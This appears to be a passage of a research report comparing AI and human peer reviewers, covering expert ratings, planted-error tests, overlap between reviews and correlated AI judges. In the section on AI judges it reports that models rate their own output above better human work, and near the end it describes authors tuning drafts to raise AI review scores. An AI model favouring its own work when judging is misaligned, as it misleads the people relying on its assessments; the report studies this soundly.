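| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in 13 of the best human reviewer's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in seven for GPT-5.2 and almost one in five for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But GPT-5.2 scored about 12 percentage points higher than the best human on the three tests combined (95% interval 3 to 20), because its correct criticisms were more often important. On the same combined measure, the other two models did not differ significantly from the best human, and all three models scored higher than the worst human.

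These rates don't show how many good criticisms each reviewer made. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviewers had no limit. Across all the ratings, 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers passed all three tests, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. This difference may explain why the scientists, when they compared whole reviews, judged GPT-5.2 equal to or better than the best human in only 48.6% of cases, and the other two models in about 30%.

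Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped them by letting them leave out doubtful points. Their later tests, which used an AI judge, give mixed evidence. Raising GPT-5.4's limit from five to fifteen doubled the number of criticisms it made, and the share that passed stayed at about 95%. For Claude Opus 4.7, 71% of criticisms passed with a limit of five, but only 58% passed in another group's system that produced almost 19 per paper.

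### How far the scientists agreed

Two scientists independently rated the same 908 criticisms, which covered 27 of the papers. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82.

If both scientists called the same share *p* of the criticisms correct, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the 85.8% agreement and kappa of 0.28 imply that *p* is about 0.89. Each scientist therefore called about 11% of the criticisms wrong, and both called the same criticism wrong in about 4% of cases. When one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

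This random disagreement mostly cancels out over hundreds of ratings, so it doesn't undermine the averages in the table, but one expert's verdict on one criticism is weak evidence. The scientists agreed even less about significance, at 59.9% across the three categories, and GPT-5.2's lead depends mainly on significance.

A bias that the scientists shared would not cancel out, and they knew which reviewers were AI because the final questionnaire asked them to compare AI reviewers with human ones. The models probably got higher evidence ratings because the researchers told them to support every criticism with quotations and comments, which journals do not require of their reviewers. Every paper in the sample was eventually published, so the results do not show how well AI reviewers criticise work that a journal rejects.

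### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 correctly objected that a particle physics paper did not release enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist would not have made this criticism because, according to the expert, the experiment's teams keep this material inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and nobody expects authors to publish it.

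Another 46 comments were complaints about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37 cases, the AI reviewer reported something as missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for ignoring a known tendency of climate models to underestimate fine-particle pollution, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text correcting for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to models summarising the paper, supplement, code and search results, and losing details, when the material exceeds what they can hold at once.

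Some of these mistakes are easier to catch than others. An editor can often refute a claim that something is missing by searching the manuscript. But a demand that goes against a field's customs looks reasonable to anyone outside the field, so the editor needs a specialist to recognise the mistake.

The remaining common complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated one another (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or long-winded without telling the author what to change (24). Nine comments were about AI reviewers faulting authors for overlooking evidence published after the manuscript.

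Another 132 comments described strengths. The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers' attention to statistics and methods (45 comments), their reading of the authors' code (28) and their technical knowledge of the subject (27). In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper's equations with its algorithm and code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. No other reviewer noticed this. The expert who rated the criticism said they do not regularly read the code because it takes too long.

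### An experiment with well-paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reports a much more favourable result for AI reviewers. King and Worthington looked for the best human reviews they could find and took them from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that reviews faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. The service hides the authors' names, picks expert reviewers from other institutions, pays them well, and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The experiment used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which gave 124 papers with 134 human reviews.

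Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received only the anonymised manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. In the other, it had a custom prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, first listed the topics relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures would not be judged on its figures. It then judged the AI and human reviews blind. Three former editors of major journals also each judged ten pairs of reviews.

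The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion, and the former editors preferred them too. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

Kim and colleagues found the reverse of this last result. In their study, GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong nearly twice as often as those of the best human (13.8% against 7.7%). Both results may be right. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model, and King and Worthington ran it at its highest reasoning setting. It read only a manuscript in one condition and a manuscript plus search results in the other, while the earlier models also had to keep track of supplements and code, where they lost details. The two studies also used different papers. But their judges differed too, as Kim and colleagues relied on scientists with expertise in each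 paper's subfield, and King and Worthington on AI models and former editors.

The judging method may have helped the AI reviews in two other ways. In one of its three assessments, GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews in each of King and Worthington's pairs overall without seeing the paper, so it could judge whether a review was detailed and clear but not whether it was right. Scoring by topic also rewards broad coverage. A human who spent two pages on one fatal flaw would score lower than an AI reviewer on most of the other topics, even if the author needed to hear only about that flaw.

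King and Worthington anticipated some of these objections. They had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, in case GPT-5.5 preferred AI prose, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They did not measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers.

### Three comparisons at journals

Medical and biological journals have produced three smaller comparisons, and they do not agree.

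Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of which it had accepted. They obtained 77 human reviews from the journal's files and generated 41 more with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 by hand in one format to remove features that would identify the AI reviews. Two editors who did not know the source scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The largest gaps were in precision and in balance between a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The text reports five significant advantages for the AI reviews, but the table shows six.

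The AI reviewers' recommendations matched the journal's final decision on 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that the AI reviews are "non-inferior" on this measure, but the sample is too small to show that. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI reviewers matching the decision about 26 percentage points less often to 17 points more often. Like the ICLR area chairs, the editors had read the human reviews before they decided, which favours the humans. The models could search the web, and all 40 papers were eventually published somewhere, so a model may have found some of the published versions, which could favour the AI reviewers.

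Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok reached a less favourable conclusion from 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. According to King and Worthington's summary, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar and colleagues consider AI useful for screening basic errors, but they think it lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

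In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) worked with Review Commons, a service that reviews biology preprints without deciding whether to publish them, to give authors an extra review from an AI system called qed. On a scale from 0 to 5, 109 authors rated the human reviews higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and based on evidence. They rated the human and AI reviews about equal in clarity and politeness.

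This comparison put the AI reviewer at a disadvantage, because authors compared one AI report with the combined reports of typically three people. Authors also knew which was which, and fewer than a third of the 408 contacted took part. Two of the three researchers founded qed, so the result went against their commercial interest, but the third manages Review Commons, which came out ahead.

### Why the choice of judge matters

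| Study | Judges | Did they know which reviews were AI? | Better rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Scientists in the paper's subfield | Yes | Best human on correctness; GPT-5.2 on all three tests together |
| Lemberger and colleagues | The paper's authors | Yes | Human reviewers |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two editors | No | AI |
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | No | AI |

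Judges who knew the paper or its subfield well rated the human reviewers more favorably than judges who knew the subject less well. One explanation is that experts notice errors and shallow points that others miss. But only the expert judges knew which reviews came from AI, so prejudice against AI could produce the same pattern. The two groups also judged reviews from different models. A study in which subject experts rated the newest models' criticisms without knowing their source would separate these explanations.

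**AI models as judges.** An AI judge is inexpensive and can read every review, but it may favour text like its own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. If models show a similar preference when judging reviews, they could rank an AI review above a better human one.

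King and Worthington reduced this risk by using a judge from a different company. Family resemblance may matter little, since Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that models favoured stories from their own family only slightly. But models from different companies can still share tastes that humans do not. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores GPT and Claude reviewers gave to ICLR papers correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. King and Worthington's reviewer and judge also come from the two companies that make GPT and Claude.

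Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether AI models could take over the scientists' job of rating criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. But scientists called about 89% of these criticisms correct, so a judge that called every criticism correct would have done just as well without finding any of the wrong ones.

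The researchers then built a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge applies the three tests. Three models appear both there and in the original study:

| AI reviewer | Passed all three tests, according to scientists | Passed, according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark uses 78 papers instead of 82, too small a change to explain gaps of 22 and 29 points. The AI judge ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists did, so it may be good enough to choose between AI reviewers, but its pass rates are a poor guide to how many criticisms an expert would endorse. The same caution applies to the 95% pass rate for GPT-5.4.

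This problem also arises in other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for freelance projects. The judge opens the human's and the AI's work in real software and decides whether a client would accept it. The centre still concludes that human judges are necessary.

**Editors.** Editors have read many reviews and can tell which ones would help them decide, but they usually have not studied the paper as closely as its reviewers or authors. Li (2026) argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* that King and Worthington's former editors could not truly assess the scientific depth of the reviews for this reason. Similarly, Zancanaro and colleagues' editors scored the rewritten reviews for qualities such as focus and precision without checking each criticism against the manuscript.

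Authors know their own paper best and recognise a misreading at once, but they also have the most to gain from a gentle review and may prefer one that asks them for less work. Li accepts that this could distort their judgment, but considers a long review that misses the central scientific issues far worse than a demanding one. Authors at AAAI-26 were much more positive about AI reviews than those in Lemberger's study, perhaps in part because they rated reviews one at a time instead of comparing one AI report with a whole panel.

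**Subject experts.** Specialists with no stake in the paper are the best available judges, but they often disagree and their assessments take a lot of time. In Kim and colleagues' study, one assessment of one paper took about 4.3 hours. At that rate, having two experts check the AI reviews of 50 papers would take roughly 430 hours of their time, though less if they rated only the AI criticisms. Checking only the criticisms that could change a decision could save more time.

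### Planted-error tests

Expert ratings show whether the criticisms in a review are right, but not which errors the review missed, because nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws. A planted-error test measures missed errors by inserting known flaws into papers and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Biswas and colleagues built such a test, called SPECS, for the system that reviewed papers at AAAI-26. They had a language model edit the source files of papers accepted the year before, introducing one flaw at a time. They kept an edit only if the altered paper still compiled without errors, which left 783 flaws of five kinds. The AI reviewer then reviewed each altered paper, and another model judged whether the review explicitly identified the planted flaw and supported that criticism.

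The AAAI-26 system examines a paper in five specialised stages, which cover its story (how it frames its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when checking significance. It then combines the findings into a review, criticises its own draft and revises it. For comparison, the researchers also asked for a review with a single prompt.

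| Kind of planted flaw | Number | Single prompt | Matching specialised stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found 500 of the 783 flaws, compared with 336 for the single prompt, so a venue that tests a model with one simple prompt may underestimate what the same model can do in a more elaborate system. The full system still missed more than a third of the flaws, including about a quarter of the correctness flaws, the category where it did best.

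It did worst on significance, which concerns a paper's importance and its relation to earlier work. This fits the scientists' complaint that AI reviewers lack knowledge of the field. The specialised stage identified 82 of the 154 significance flaws, but the final review included only 69, so an area chair with access to the separate stages would have seen flaws that the review left out.

SPECS has no human comparison, so the 64% doesn't show whether the system is better or worse than a person. For an October 2026 medRxiv preprint, Brian and colleagues inserted errors into clinical trial reports and compared how many AI and people found. Li accepts that finding errors is a strength of AI, but objects that the exercise has little in common with normal reviewing in the life sciences, where much of the work is judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the conclusions matter.

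### What planted errors leave out

SPECS measures how many planted flaws a reviewer finds and ignores everything else in the review. A system that listed 50 objections to every paper would be more likely to find the planted flaw and would lose no points for the other 49. For an editor, false alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions contain a serious error and an AI reviewer detects 64 of them. If it also reports a serious error in 20% of the 900 sound papers, it produces 180 false alarms, and about a quarter of its warnings are right (64 of 244). If the false alarm rate is 5%, there are 45 false alarms and 59% of the warnings are right. An editor who knows only the detection rate cannot tell which case to expect.

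A venue can measure false alarms by running the AI reviewer on both the original and the altered version of each paper. If the reviewer makes the same objection to both, it has not detected the planted flaw, even if the objection happens to match it. Such matches can occur because AI reviewers often repeat stock questions. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers. Experts would still need to check the objections to the originals, since published papers contain real errors too.

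The choice of flaws is another limit. A language model can easily change a number, weaken an argument or remove a comparison in a paper's source file. It is much harder to plant a flaw that runs through a whole project, such as fabricated data or an experiment that cannot answer its question. A model may also tend to plant the kinds of flaws that other models are good at finding, and in SPECS a model decides whether the reviewer found them. A high score is therefore evidence about familiar types of error. Recognising those types would help a reviewer less on a test that human specialists wrote for their own field.

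PeerReview Bench also uses real criticisms to look for omissions, measuring what share of the human criticisms that passed all three tests the AI reviewer raised too. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 matched 39% of them, GPT-5.4 matched 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched 14%. With a limit of fifteen, GPT-5.4 matched 42%. Even the reviewer with the highest pass rate missed more than half of the good human criticisms, although human reviewers also raise few of one another's points.

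## Interpreting disagreement between human and AI reviewers

An area chair who receives several human reviews and an AI report will nearly always find that they disagree. Much of this disagreement is normal, because two careful people who read the same paper also notice different things. The right response depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Reviewers can give a paper different scores, criticise different parts of it, or make different criticisms of the same part.

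A difference in scores is the least informative kind of disagreement for the chair, because the reviewers may have found different flaws, weighted the same flaws differently, or have different scoring habits. GPT-5.1 scored ICLR papers three points higher than humans on average, so a 7 from the model and a 4 from a person is a normal gap and doesn't suggest that the paper is unusual.

When reviewers criticise different parts of a paper, they usually don't contradict each other. One may object to the statistics and another to the framing, and both may be right. The chair learns that neither review is complete. A reviewer who doesn't mention a problem may not have looked for it, so the omission is weak evidence that the problem is absent.

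Disagreements are easiest to resolve when reviewers make different criticisms of the same part of a paper, because the chair knows which passage to read. The criticisms may be compatible, as in Kim and colleagues' example of two reviewers who object to Figure 2, one because the error bars are missing and the other because the colour scheme is hard to read. But if one reviewer calls a control experiment inadequate and the other calls it excessive, at least one of them is wrong.

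### Overlap on the 82 *Nature*-family papers

Kim and colleagues measured the last two kinds of disagreement in the study of 82 *Nature*-family papers. They compared each criticism with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper, which gave 65,704 pairs. They counted two criticisms as the same if both identified the same fault in the same place, even if they cited different evidence.

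| Who wrote the two criticisms | Same criticism | Same place, different criticism | Different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 3.4% | 8.4% | 88.3% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 5.1% | 14.8% | 80.1% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.9% | 20.2% | 58.9% |

These are percentages of pairs of criticisms, so they depend on how many criticisms each review contains. Two reviewers with nine criticisms each produce 81 pairs, so three shared points give a match rate of only 3.7%. Two reviewers with four criticisms each produce 16 pairs, so one shared point gives a match rate of 6%. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and the AI reviews 4.2. Multiplying each percentage by the number of criticisms in the other review gives roughly 0.3 matches per criticism between two humans and 0.9 between two AI reviewers. The AI reviewers still repeated each other much more than humans did,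 but the gap is closer to threefold than sixfold.

The human figure is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and in a test on 164 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that were different. An error rate of 3% hardly affects the AI figure, but it is about as large as the human overlap. Before Kim and colleagues corrected for these errors, GPT-5.4 must have matched about 6% of the human pairs, about half of them wrongly. The corrected figure of 3.4% has a 95% interval from 0 to 7.7%. The test set contained no pairs of two human criticisms, so the correction depends on GPT-5.4 having the same error rate on them.

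Authors and chairs may care more about how many of a human reviewer's criticisms they would still receive from someone else.

| Compared with one human reviewer | Places also criticised | Criticisms also made |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A single AI reviewer made about as many of a human's criticisms as a second human did, although its list was half as long. The three AI reviewers together looked at most of the places that worried humans but made 46.3% of the humans' criticisms. If each had found 27.1% of those criticisms independently, together they would have found 1 − 0.729³, or 61%. They found fewer because they often found the same ones. Three humans would also overlap more than independent reviewers would, because some flaws are obvious to everyone, but Kim and colleagues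 give no figure for three humans.

The AI reviewers were better at finding the criticisms that mattered. One AI reviewer also made 36.3% of the human criticisms that had passed all three of the scientists' tests, and all three AI reviewers together made 59.2%, which leaves about four in ten that none of them raised.

Of the AI criticisms, 26.0% had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made, a difference small enough to be chance. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less important, and 48.1% of them passed all three tests, compared with 54.8% of the matched ones. A chair who discards AI criticisms because no human mentioned them will therefore discard one that passes all three tests about half the time.

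### Replacing a human reviewer with an AI reviewer

Kim and colleagues also simulated different panels, using the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Criticisms that failed at least one test | Good criticisms that only one reviewer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI reviewer | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AI reviewers | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
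| Three AI reviewers | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

On average, replacing one of the three human reviewers with an AI reviewer removed about three poor criticisms without reducing the number of good and distinctive ones. Replacing all three halved the number of good and distinctive criticisms.

The last column exaggerates the loss, however, because it excludes any criticism made by more than one reviewer. If all three AI reviewers find the same fatal flaw, it isn't counted, although the author still hears about it. This affects the panel of three AI reviewers most because it makes many duplicate criticisms. The simulation also counts only written criticisms. It leaves out other work that human reviewers do, such as judging the authors' reply and arguing with the other reviewers, so it doesn't show that a panel of two humans and one AI reviewer would make equally good decisions.

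### What each type of reviewer stresses

Some disagreement is predictable because AI and human reviewers tend to focus on different weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses listed in reviews of the 300 ICLR 2026 papers they studied into 14 themes. Reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 more often listed missing comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one should beat. Human reviews more often listed heavy computing requirements. This may be because a reviewer can spot a missing baseline in the results table but needs experience running such methods to know which requirements are too high to be practical.

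Other comparisons find different emphases. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers and found that nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity. Several devoted a larger share to reproducibility, by 13 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 8 for Qwen3-235B. *PeerCheck* (2026) tested the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 and found that they overemphasised theory and gave too little attention to methods and experiments. This seems to conflict with the many complaints about baselines, but the models and the ways of sorting criticisms differ. A venue can't assume that its own system has the same emphases as a model in someone else's study.

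Human and AI reviewers may also raise different criticisms because they read different parts of the paper. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a study by Ghosh and colleagues found that more than half of the weaknesses LLM reviewers list come from the appendix, which many human reviewers skim or skip.

### How much AI reviews resemble each other

Baumann and colleagues measured similarity between whole reviews instead of individual criticisms. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about and how it is worded, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

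Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, while reviews of the same paper by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.882. They then repeated the comparison with only the weaknesses and the questions to authors, because two reviews of one paper are bound to look alike where they summarise it. The average fell to 0.658 for human reviews but only to 0.835 for AI reviews.

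AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did. The average similarity between reviews of unrelated papers was 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. A comment that would fit almost any paper gives a chair little reason to accept or reject a particular one.

Embeddings can't show whether two reviewers found the same fault, since two reviews can make different objections in similar language. Embedding results support the *Nature*-family results, which compare the criticisms themselves, but could not replace them.

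### Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 for papers whose main authors were AI systems. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions with the same prompt. The models scored papers from 1 to 6, and their scores correlated at 0.48 on average.

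The models agreed moderately well on which papers were better, but their average scores were far apart, at 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each of the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0 went to one human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. These gaps are hard to interpret because the organisers had selected the papers for their high AI scores. Some papers were in the sample only because a model had overrated them, which makes generous models look worse and harsh ones look better. With only one human review per paper, there is also no way to tell how much two human reviewers would have differed.

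One paper's abstract did not match its contents, including conflicting claims about which biomarker (a biological sign of disease) best predicted patients' outcomes. All three models noticed the mismatch, and they agreed because the flaw was real. In another case, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only their best results.

### Shared judgment or shared error

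In Baumann and colleagues' 60-paper sample, the correlation was 0.49 between two AI scores, 0.15 between an AI score and a human score, and 0.137 between two human scores. Agents4Science found a similar correlation between AI scores, 0.48, but the two results aren't independent because Baumann and colleagues adapted the Agents4Science prompt and used nearly the same setup.

Two calculations help to interpret these numbers. Both are the author's own and do not come from Baumann and colleagues.

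**How many independent opinions the AI reviewers provide.** Suppose that *n* reviewers' scores each have a variance of 1 and that every pair of scores correlates at *ρ*. The variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent scores has a variance of 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

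With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.49, three AI reviewers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones (3/1.98), and ten to about 1.8. Adding more cannot raise this above about 2 (1/0.49). With the human correlation of 0.137, three reviewers are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones and ten to about 4.5.

The calculation assumes that every pair of AI reviewers is equally correlated, but Baumann and colleagues measured only one pair of models. With 60 papers, the 95% interval for the 0.49 correlation is about 0.27 to 0.66, so three AI reviewers could be equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.9 independent ones.

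The more important assumption is that whatever the AI reviewers share is error. If they agree because they all judge the paper's quality accurately, the shared part is what the chair wants. The Spearman-Brown formula, which treats the shared part as the paper's quality, gives the average of three such scores a reliability of 0.74, much better than a panel of three humans. Whether a correlation of 0.49 is good or bad therefore depends on what the models share, which the chair can't determine from the correlation alone.

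Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, could distinguish correct agreement from shared mistakes because the tasks had reference answers. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When only mistakes were counted, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best single model. The tasks were simpler than peer review and the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the results show that models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

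Two noisy scores can't correlate strongly, even if the reviewers see the same merits in a paper. If all AI and human reviewers shared one underlying view and differed only by independent noise, an AI score and a human score should correlate at √(0.137 × 0.49), or 0.26. The observed correlation is 0.15, about 0.58 of that. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups share the same view, so 0.58 suggests that AI scores have something in common that human scores do not.

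This result is fragile because it wrongly treats the two models as interchangeable. GPT-5.1 alone correlated with human scores at 0.26, the maximum the calculation allows, which gives a result of 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.12, which gives 0.46. Combining the models also artificially lowers the correlation, because GPT-5.1 gave higher scores overall. Averaging the two separate correlations gives 0.19, for a result of 0.73. Using the human correlation from the whole conference (0.18) instead of the sample's (0.137) lowers the original result to about 0.5. The evidence for a separate AI view is therefore suggestive at best.

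A separate AI view wouldn't have to be mistaken either. The models might give higher scores to polished prose, or detect inconsistencies that hurried humans miss. Baumann and colleagues think shared bias from similar training data is more likely, and that it would do more harm than scattered human errors, which partly cancel out. That danger is real, but their data can't show how much of the 0.49 shared bias explains.

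### Whether one prompt explains the similarity

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated reviews came from a single prompt, so the models may have looked alike partly because they followed the same instructions. The same limitation applies to the *Nature*-family study, where all three models received the same prompt. It asked for no more than five criticisms, and reviewers limited to five are more likely to choose the same obvious ones.

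The real ICLR 2026 reviews provide a partial test, because reviewers who used AI presumably chose many different models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of different papers and found an average similarity of 0.486 among reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 among the rest. The gap of 0.019 is far smaller than the simulated gaps of 0.083 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.176 for GPT-5.1, so most of the effect in the simulation probably came from its setup. The gap shrank to 0.009 when they compared only reviews of similar length. But the comparison group included reviews that people had written with AI help, which would hide part of any difference.

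Gusev's study is a stronger test because it compares criticisms and covers real reviews from several conferences and journals. GPT-6 Luna split each review into separate criticisms and grouped those that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. Gusev then measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they shared by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raised six problems, another raised nine, and they shared two, the overlap would be 2/6, or 33%.

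Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 4.5 percentage points at ICLR in 2026 and 2027 and by 5.4 points across five journal sources. Because the comparison is within papers, AI users reviewing papers with more obvious flaws can't explain the difference.

Gusev also tested two other explanations. Reviews in the same AI style might be easier to match, so Gusev had a model polish or rewrite human reviews from before 2023 without changing their substance. This raised the overlap by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. The detector might also flag people who tend to make common criticisms. But in reviews from 2020 to 2023, before AI reviewing was widespread, those with the highest detector scores did not overlap noticeably more than the others.

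From ICLR 2026 to ICLR 2027, the average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% to 21.3%, and the number of new problems a third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviews may contain AI criticisms that reviewers put into their own words, but Gusev can't rule out other causes.

Changing the setup can help. *ScholarPeer* (2026) uses several AI agents to search the literature and question the paper. Its reviews of a paper differed from one another more than those of other AI systems (0.31 on the study's measure, against at most 0.25) but less than those of human committees (0.43). *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that prompting models to review as experts made their criticism more systematic, but their reviews still differed from human ones. In Kohli's tests, nine models were still worth only two to two and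 a half votes after changes to the prompt or the randomness of the answers.

A different setup can therefore make AI reviews more varied, but the similarity remained in all of these tests. The objection also matters less to a venue than to a researcher, because a conference that runs one system on every submission, as AAAI-26 did, has only one setup.

### What a split should prompt a chair to check

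If the human and AI scores differ, the chair should compare the AI score with the scores that the same system gave to other papers at the venue. A 2 from a model that gives almost every paper a 2 is no reason to reopen a case. If the score is unusual for that system, the chair should look for the criticism that explains it, and disregard a low score that no specific and serious criticism supports.

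A criticism that only the AI reviewer raised is worth checking if it would affect the decision. The chair can check whether the manuscript or its supplement already addresses the point, and can ask a human reviewer whether researchers in the field would expect what the AI reviewer demands. Nearly one in five of the unmatched criticisms in the *Nature*-family study were wrong, so the chair should not make such criticisms conditions for acceptance without checking them.

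If a human reviewer reports a serious flaw and the AI report does not mention it, the chair should not treat the omission as evidence in the paper's favor, because even three AI reviewers together missed about 40% of the good human criticisms. The chair should be especially careful when the flaw concerns a topic that the venue's AI system tends to neglect, such as computing requirements or clarity.

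When several AI reviewers agree with each other but disagree with the human reviewers, they should count as one or two opinions at most. The chair should look at the evidence they cite instead of the number of reports. If they all point to the same equation or table, someone who understands it can check whether they are right.

When a human and an AI reviewer make different criticisms of the same passage, the chair should read the passage and decide whether both can be true. If they conflict, asking the authors or the human reviewer a specific question will usually be more useful than getting another general review.

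Close agreement between a human review and the AI report is also worth checking, because the human may have used a similar model, which would make the two reports closer to one opinion than two. Gusev warns against using an AI detector's label to justify action against an individual reviewer. The chair can instead ask the reviewer during the discussion to explain the main objection and show where in the paper the problem lies.

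## When papers are written to please the AI reviewer

Nearly all the tests described so far used papers whose authors were not trying to please an AI reviewer. Once a venue uses an AI reviewer, authors can run the same kind of model on their drafts, change the wording and submit whichever version scores highest. They cannot test drafts this way on human reviewers. Hatzel and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

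An AI score can become a weaker guide to research quality when authors write to please the AI reviewer. Suppose the score is the sum of two parts, one for the quality of the research and one for its presentation, each with a variance of 1. Careful researchers tend to write carefully, so suppose the two parts correlate at 0.5. The score then correlates with research quality at 1.5/√3, or 0.87. If some authors improve their presentation with little effort and others don't, presentation may no longer correlate with quality, and the score's correlation with quality then falls to 1/√2, or 0.71.

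The harm in this example comes from uneven polishing. If every author polished every paper to the same standard, the ranking would depend only on the research, although a fixed acceptance threshold would let too many papers through.

### One automatic rewrite

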